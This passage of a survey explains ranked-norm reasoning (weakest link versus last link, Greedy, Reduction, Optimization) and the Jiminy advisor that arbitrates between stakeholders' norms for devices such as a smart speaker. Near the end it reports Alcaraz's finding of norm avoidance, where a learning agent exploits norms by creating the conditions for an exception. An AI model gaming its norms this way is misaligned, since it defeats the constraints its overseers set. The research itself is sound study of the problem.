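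Pardo and colleagues leave open whether to add auxiliary arguments, as Liao and colleagues did for Optimization, or weaken context independence. Auxiliary arguments help because they can defeat other arguments and be defeated without contradicting anything. In the party example, one could add an argument that defeats itself and that no other arguments except the two long chains can defeat. The set {b, c} would not defeat it, so the set would not be stable. But the graph would then contain nodes that don't represent any reason someone could give the host. Weakening context independence keeps every node an ordinary argument, but one can no longer explain why one of two arguments wins by looking only at those two.

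They also tried changing the logic. Their parallel version can apply several tied rules in one step, so it returns {b, c} alongside the other two sets, as weakest link does. The match is still incomplete. A counterexample has four rules: a (rank 1), c (rank 1), "if a, then b" (rank 2) and "if a and c, then not b" (rank 2). Both versions of default logic allow b or ¬b. Weakest link allows only b, because it ignores the shared rule for a, and the argument for ¬b still depends on c, which has rank 1. The traditional form of weakest link counts shared rules, so the arguments tie and it allows both outcomes. Pardo and colleagues prove that this traditional form never misses an output of default logic, although it may add others.

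### Weakest link or last link for norms

These technical differences reflect a disagreement about what a rank means. Pardo and colleagues call a rank prescriptive if it fixes the order in which one applies the rules, and descriptive if it indicates how desirable it is to apply each rule. Default logic implements the prescriptive reading, and weakest link approximates it. Last link fits the descriptive reading. On that reading, following the Captain and the Colonel (ranks 1 and 3) in the Order puzzle is more desirable than following the Captain and the Major (ranks 1 and 2).

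Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken, who developed the ASPIC+ framework, choose different principles for facts and for norms. Two of the standard examples have the same structure as the Order puzzle. In one, a person born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but this person loves fitness, and fitness lovers presumably don't like whisky. In the other, a person who snores in a library is misbehaving, and the library should deny access to people who misbehave. But this person is a professor, and professors should have access.

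In the Scot example, Modgil and Prakken favor weakest link, because doubt about an early step carries over to the conclusion. In the professor example, they lean toward last link. The rule on access applies as long as snoring counts as misbehavior. Once we accept that it does, the conflict is between two rules about access, and they think the strength of the factual claim should not help decide it.

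Pardo and colleagues find this compelling but not general. Their most relevant reply for ranked norms is that some systems contain no uncertain factual rules. In Liao and colleagues' systems, the facts are given and every rank belongs to a norm, so the comparison has no factual strength to exclude. The weak link in the Colonel's chain is the Captain's authority, which is not obviously irrelevant to what O'Reilly should do about the window.

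The choice between weakest link and last link makes no difference in systems where only facts can trigger norms, because each argument then contains a single norm, which is both its weakest link and its last. O'Reilly would have to turn the heat on and keep the window shut, and the Colonel's order would apply only once the heat was actually on. Other systems always prefer factual arguments to arguments about obligations, to prevent wishful thinking. Modgil and Prakken's reasoning does not carry over to them either.

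Another reply uses an example where the factual claim is doubtful. A zombie has slapped Rob, which is weak evidence that he is infected (rank 1). If he is infected, one should lock him up (rank 1) and one should kill him (rank 3). There is also a general norm not to kill him (rank 2). Under last link, the norm to kill him wins because 3 is higher than 2, so one should kill Rob. Under weakest link, the argument for killing him has strength 1 and loses, so one should lock him up and not kill him.

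Weakest link clearly gives the better answer here, but the example relies on a common scale. The rank of the infection rule stands for a probability of at least 0.1, while the other ranks stand for the importance of norms. The example includes no reason why a probability of 0.1 should count for less than a norm of rank 2.

Dung's case for last link rests on a different axiom, credulous cumulativity, which requires an acceptable set to remain acceptable when some of its conclusions are added to the facts. His example is a dean who is presumably a professor (rank 1). Professors presumably teach (rank 3), but administrators, who include deans, presumably do not (rank 2). Under weakest link, the conclusion is that the dean does not teach, but once someone confirms that the dean is a professor, the conclusion becomes that the dean teaches. Under last link, the dean teaches in both cases.

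The same reversal occurs in the Order puzzle. Under weakest link, O'Reilly must turn the heat on and keep the window shut. Once he turns the heat on, h becomes a fact. The Colonel's order then forms its own chain with rank 3 and defeats the Major's order, so O'Reilly must open the window. He has changed his obligations merely by carrying one of them out. Prakken, Modgil and Gerard Vreeswijk have questioned the axiom, arguing that a conclusion may properly support stronger arguments once it becomes a fact. That defense is convincing for beliefs, where confirmation is new evidence, but less so for orders, because anyone who issues an order should expect someone to obey it.

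Pardo and colleagues suspect that Dung's axioms were designed with last link in mind, and call for principles that weakest link satisfies and last link does not. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) proves that both orderings are "reasonable", a technical condition used to ensure that an argumentation system gives rational results, so this more basic requirement does not decide between them. Last link also has a drawback in Liao and colleagues' setting, where it sometimes yields no stable extension. For a chain of command whose orders people carry out one after another, the reversal seems to matter more than the occasional lack of a stable extension, because it occurs with as few as three norms.

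### Computing cost

Liao and colleagues describe Greedy as computationally efficient but warn that computing Reduction and Optimization through stable extensions is demanding for large codes.

Much of the computation comes from listing the arguments. Suppose a code offers two routes from one statement to the next, each made of two norms, and repeats this pattern 10 times. It has 40 norms, but 1,024 different chains run from its first statement to its last. With 20 repetitions, it has 80 norms and more than a million such chains. Tuomo Lehtonen, Johannes Wallner and Matti Järvisalo (2022) studied the complexity of stable extensions in ASPIC+ under the traditional form of weakest link. According to Pardo and colleagues, Lehtonen's team restated the problem in terms of sets of defeasible elements, such as rules, instead of sets of arguments.

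Optimization does not need the graph. It checks once per norm which statements the context can reach, so 1,000 norms require 1,000 checks, each following at most 1,000 arrows. The warning therefore applies to Optimization's translation into arguments, not to the procedure itself. Reduction, by contrast, has to find a guess that reproduces itself. Testing one guess takes a single run of Greedy, but n atomic statements allow up to 3ⁿ consistent guesses, since each statement can be obligatory, forbidden or neither.

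A user who only wants the obligations can thus run Greedy or Optimization directly, and build arguments only for the obligations that someone questions.

### Where the ranks come from

All of these methods take the ranks as given. In the Order puzzle, the ranks come from the officers' positions, but Pardo and colleagues also list recency and specificity as common grounds for ranking norms. A later law may override an earlier one, and a rule for a special case may override a general rule.

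*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) treats the method of resolving conflicts as an interchangeable policy. It discusses weakest link and last link as two criteria among several. Some alternatives need no initial ranks. For example, Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim rank arguments by their number of attackers, so the ranking comes from the graph.

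The choice of policy can matter more than the choice of procedure. Suppose the Colonel gave his order first, the Major a week later and the Captain yesterday. If later orders outrank earlier ones, the Captain's and the Colonel's orders swap places in the ranking, and the three procedures no longer disagree.

Policies can also break ties. Two orders from the same Colonel have equal authority, but one is usually more recent. Ranking by authority first and date second would give most codes the total ordering that Liao and colleagues' results require. It would not help with two clauses of a single order, which have the same author and date.

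## From one ranked code to several stakeholders in the Jiminy advisor

Ranking norms by authority and then by date works only if they all come from one hierarchy. A smart speaker in a living room is subject to several codes at once: its manufacturer's programming, the country's law, and the household's wishes about what it records. If the speaker overhears plans for an attack, these codes may conflict, and no single authority stands above all three.

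In *The Jiminy Advisor* (2023), Liao, van der Torre, Pere Pardo of the University of Luxembourg and Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen propose a program that such a device could consult. It is named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. Nobody can be on call for every decision a device makes, so each stakeholder supplies its norms in advance. The program builds arguments from these norms and recommends a set of obligations to the device. It uses neither majority voting nor a fixed ranking of stakeholders, since they may never agree on a ranking. The paper compares their position to that of countries in international law, none of which ranks above another.

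### An earlier version with ranked values

*Building Jiminy Cricket*, a shorter paper by Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), introduced the idea but still relied on a ranking. In its example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the parents and call the police. The legal norms require calling the police, but the parents' and the manufacturer's norms oppose it. The teenager argues that medical use would not be illegal, but the house has observed that the use is recreational.

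This leaves two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the paper attaches values to the norms and ranks the values in this order: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. The case for calling the police involves legality and health, while the case against involves every value except legality.

These sets can be compared in two ways. The "democratic" principle here amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, so the case for calling the police wins because it includes legality. The "elitist" principle amounts to comparing the lowest values, which gives a tie because both sets include health. As with weakest link and last link, the result depends on how the ranking of single items is extended to sets.

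Liao and colleagues took the ranking of values as given. They expected certification authorities to supply the ranking when approving devices for sale, but named its origin as a main challenge for future work. The other challenge was fairness, because a user who enters norms last, after seeing everyone else's, could have an unfair advantage.

### Norms that establish facts

The 2023 version drops the ranked values. Like the work on ranked norms, it uses conditional norms, detachment, arguments built from norms, and Dung's extensions. A norm can now have several conditions, so an argument can branch.

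The direct debt is smaller than this overlap suggests. Liao and colleagues cite only the 2016 conference paper on ranked norms, and only once. They list it with other work that represents prioritized logics as argumentation, and note that this work does not focus on different types of norms. They do not cite the later journal article or use Greedy, Reduction or Optimization. The norms in the Jiminy advisor have no ranks at all. They come in three types instead:

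- Regulative norms create obligations.
- Permissive norms create exceptions to obligations.
- Constitutive norms establish institutional facts, such as a marriage or a contract, from brute facts. For example, a signature on a document that states terms counts as a contract.

In the Jiminy advisor, only constitutive norms can form chains. An obligation cannot trigger another norm, because allowing this leads to well-known paradoxes and makes the logic require more computation. The conflict in the Order puzzle would therefore not arise.

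The types also determine which arguments are stronger. Liao and colleagues follow Gabriella Pigozzi and van der Torre's *Arguing about Constitutive and Regulative Norms* (2018) in ranking brute facts above institutional facts, and both above obligations. Permissions also rank above obligations. Preferring facts to obligations prevents wishful thinking, that is, concluding that something is true because it ought to be. Suppose that companies whose products wear out by design should not be doing business legally in Norway, but one such company is. The fact defeats the obligation. The drawback is that violated obligations disappear from the recommendation. Liao and colleagues accept this because the device could not act on those obligations immediately anyway.

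### The smart speaker in three stages

In the paper's running example, a company registered in Norway has made a smart speaker that collects user data. The speaker has picked up signs of a grave danger to society. Five arguments follow from the stakeholders' norms:

- Compliance (law): the company made the speaker, so it must comply with the law.
- Privacy (household): the speaker collects data, so it must protect its users' privacy.
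- Reporting (household): there is a threat, so the speaker must report it to the authorities.
- Collection (manufacturer): there is a threat, so the speaker must collect data without the users' permission.
- Business (manufacturer): the company is registered in Norway, which counts as doing business there.

The paper stipulates which conclusions conflict. Privacy and compliance attack each other, as do privacy and collection. Privacy also attacks reporting, and collection attacks compliance, but not vice versa. Taken separately, each stakeholder's arguments lead to a single obligation. The law requires compliance, the manufacturer requires collection, and the household requires privacy, since its own privacy argument defeats its reporting argument. Any two of these obligations conflict.

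The advisor first puts all the stakeholders' arguments in one graph, which adds attacks between them. The combined graph has two preferred extensions, which are also its stable extensions. In one, collection defeats both compliance and privacy, so nothing defeats reporting, and the speaker must collect data and report the threat. In the other, privacy defeats its three rivals, and the speaker's only obligation is to protect privacy.

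Next, the advisor merges the norms themselves, which adds arguments. The law also requires businesses in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The legal code alone cannot apply this norm, because it does not define what counts as doing business in Norway. The manufacturer's code does, so the merged code yields a new argument for complying with the GDPR. This argument and collection attack each other, and there are now three alternatives:

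- comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat
- collect data without permission, and report the threat
- protect privacy, and comply with the GDPR

Merging the norms has made the dilemma worse, but it helps in a variant where the paper replaces the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy. The permission defeats the privacy argument, and the only extension requires the speaker to comply with the law and report the threat. According to the paper, the permission also defeats the collection argument, which is puzzling because permission to leave privacy unprotected does not contradict an order to collect data. Without this second defeat, the only extension would require collection and reporting.

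Only if a dilemma remains does the advisor use context-sensitive rules to decide whose norms prevail. This revises the attacks. (The paper's abstract lists the first two operations in the opposite order, but its definitions and summary match the order given here.) The example has three such rules:

- If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If there is a threat, the law outranks the household.
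- If there is no threat, the household outranks the law.

The law therefore outranks both other stakeholders. Compliance now defeats collection, and privacy can no longer defeat compliance. The GDPR argument, which uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, also defeats collection. The comparison ignores stakeholders that both arguments share, much as weakest link ignores shared norms. The only remaining extension requires the speaker to comply with the law and the GDPR and to report the threat.

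### When the last stage fails

Stakeholders can also disagree about the facts that trigger these rules. The advisor handles these disagreements much as Reduction handles obligations. It takes a candidate set of arguments, works out the ranking of stakeholders that the set supports, revises the defeats accordingly, and checks that the set is still an extension. The arguments about facts and rankings must also form an extension of their own before the revision. Otherwise a stakeholder could describe the situation in a way that gives it priority, then use that priority to defeat objections to its description.

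This safeguard does not cover every case, as an example from outside the paper shows. Suppose the speaker records a remark about a bomb. Under a legal norm the remark counts as a threat, and under a household norm it does not. The law requires the speaker to report it, and the household forbids this. The law outranks the household if the remark is a threat, and the household outranks the law if it is not, so whichever description is assumed prevails. Both sets pass the check, so the dilemma remains.

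Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the last stage may leave several extensions or none. The advisor could then let the device choose freely, or pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of non-conflicting extensions. In an extended abstract with the same title, Liao, Pardo and colleagues add that developers can set defaults for these cases, since they must identify morally sensitive situations in advance anyway. The abstract gives two reasons not to settle every dilemma before deployment. Stakeholders can change during a device's lifetime, and running the advisor shows which stakeholder supported which decision.

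### Who supplies the rules

A knowledge engineer elicits the norms, for example by having stakeholders fill in tables of situations and decisions. Each stakeholder is responsible for its own norms, which the others can inspect. But the paper takes the rules that rank stakeholders as given, and says only that their source depends on the domain. Someone still has to decide that the law outranks the household when there is a threat, so the problem of the ranked values remains, but it is smaller because this decision matters only when the earlier stages fail.

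The list of conflicts deserves as much scrutiny as the ranking rules. Reporting is the household's own norm, and it prevails only because compliance defeats privacy. The paper does not explain why complying with the law should rule out protecting privacy, and in the same example privacy is compatible with the GDPR, which is itself a law. If this conflict were removed and everything else stayed the same, privacy would survive the last stage and defeat reporting. The speaker would then have to protect privacy and would not be obliged to report the threat.

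The advisor's explanations at least make this step easy to find. One can explain why the speaker should report the threat by tracing the defeats back. Only privacy attacks reporting, and compliance defeats privacy. For details of this approach, Liao and colleagues refer to *Representation, Justification, and Explanation in a Value-Driven Agent* (2021), which Liao wrote with Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. The Andersons had earlier built GenEth, which uses machine learning to derive a principle for ranking actions from the judgments of professional ethicists.

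### Evidence beyond examples

The 2023 paper supports its design with worked examples and proofs, including one that the facts and obligations in an extension never contradict one another. It leaves open which conditions guarantee that a given stage resolves every dilemma, and it reports no trial with real stakeholders. The extended abstract acknowledges that, beyond the engineering problems, the shortcomings of any such method are still difficult to evaluate.

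Speed is one of those problems, because each stage can increase the number of candidate extensions exponentially. For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest working through the stages until time runs out, on the assumption that later stages improve the recommendation. Their own example undermines this assumption, because a speaker that ran out of time after merging the norms would have three alternatives instead of two.

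In a doctoral thesis supervised by van der Torre, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) lists further drawbacks of the advisor. It cannot handle uncertainty, and it approves actions beforehand without adapting to their consequences, which can make a device short-sighted. It also needs stakeholders to state all their reasons, so a manufacturer might have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies.

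Alcaraz adapted the advisor to supervise a simulated taxi that learns by trial and error. Programs representing the stakeholders argue about whether a norm, such as a ban on speeding, applies in the current situation. The taxi receives a separate signal for violations, so it can learn to put compliance before reward. These experiments are the most direct test of the approach so far, but they test a modified advisor in a small artificial world. They also led Alcaraz to the problem of norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms, for example by creating the conditions for an exception. A device that learns from rewards could exploit the Jiminy advisor's permissions in the same way.

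### From inference to dialogue

A handbook chapter by Yu, van der Torre and Markovich, *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, adds two options to the original stages. The advisor could suspend a decision until more information arrives, or the stakeholders' representatives could try to persuade one another. The chapter illustrates this with a car accident from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save either a detective or a child. The detective wants it to save the child because he expects the child to have more years to live. In the chapter's version, the robot knows that the child is terminally ill, and telling the detective could change his mind.

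The Dialogue Jiminy project (2025–2028) is about persuasion. According to the University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, each representative will have full control over how it uses its stakeholder's norms. This could ease Alcaraz's worry about disclosure, because a representative could withhold some reasons. But it would also let a skillful representative win with weaker reasons, and the project's researchers plan to study such strategies.

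The University of Luxembourg's *Organization* page describes plans to use language processing to turn stakeholders' informal norms into formal rules and to explain decisions in plain English. The team also plans to build demonstrators of the old and new systems and evaluate them on autonomous cars and food recommenders. The project's publications page lists only the 2023 paper so far. Automatic translation would reduce the work of writing norms, but the translated norms would need careful checking because one misplaced conflict can reverse the smart speaker's recommendation.
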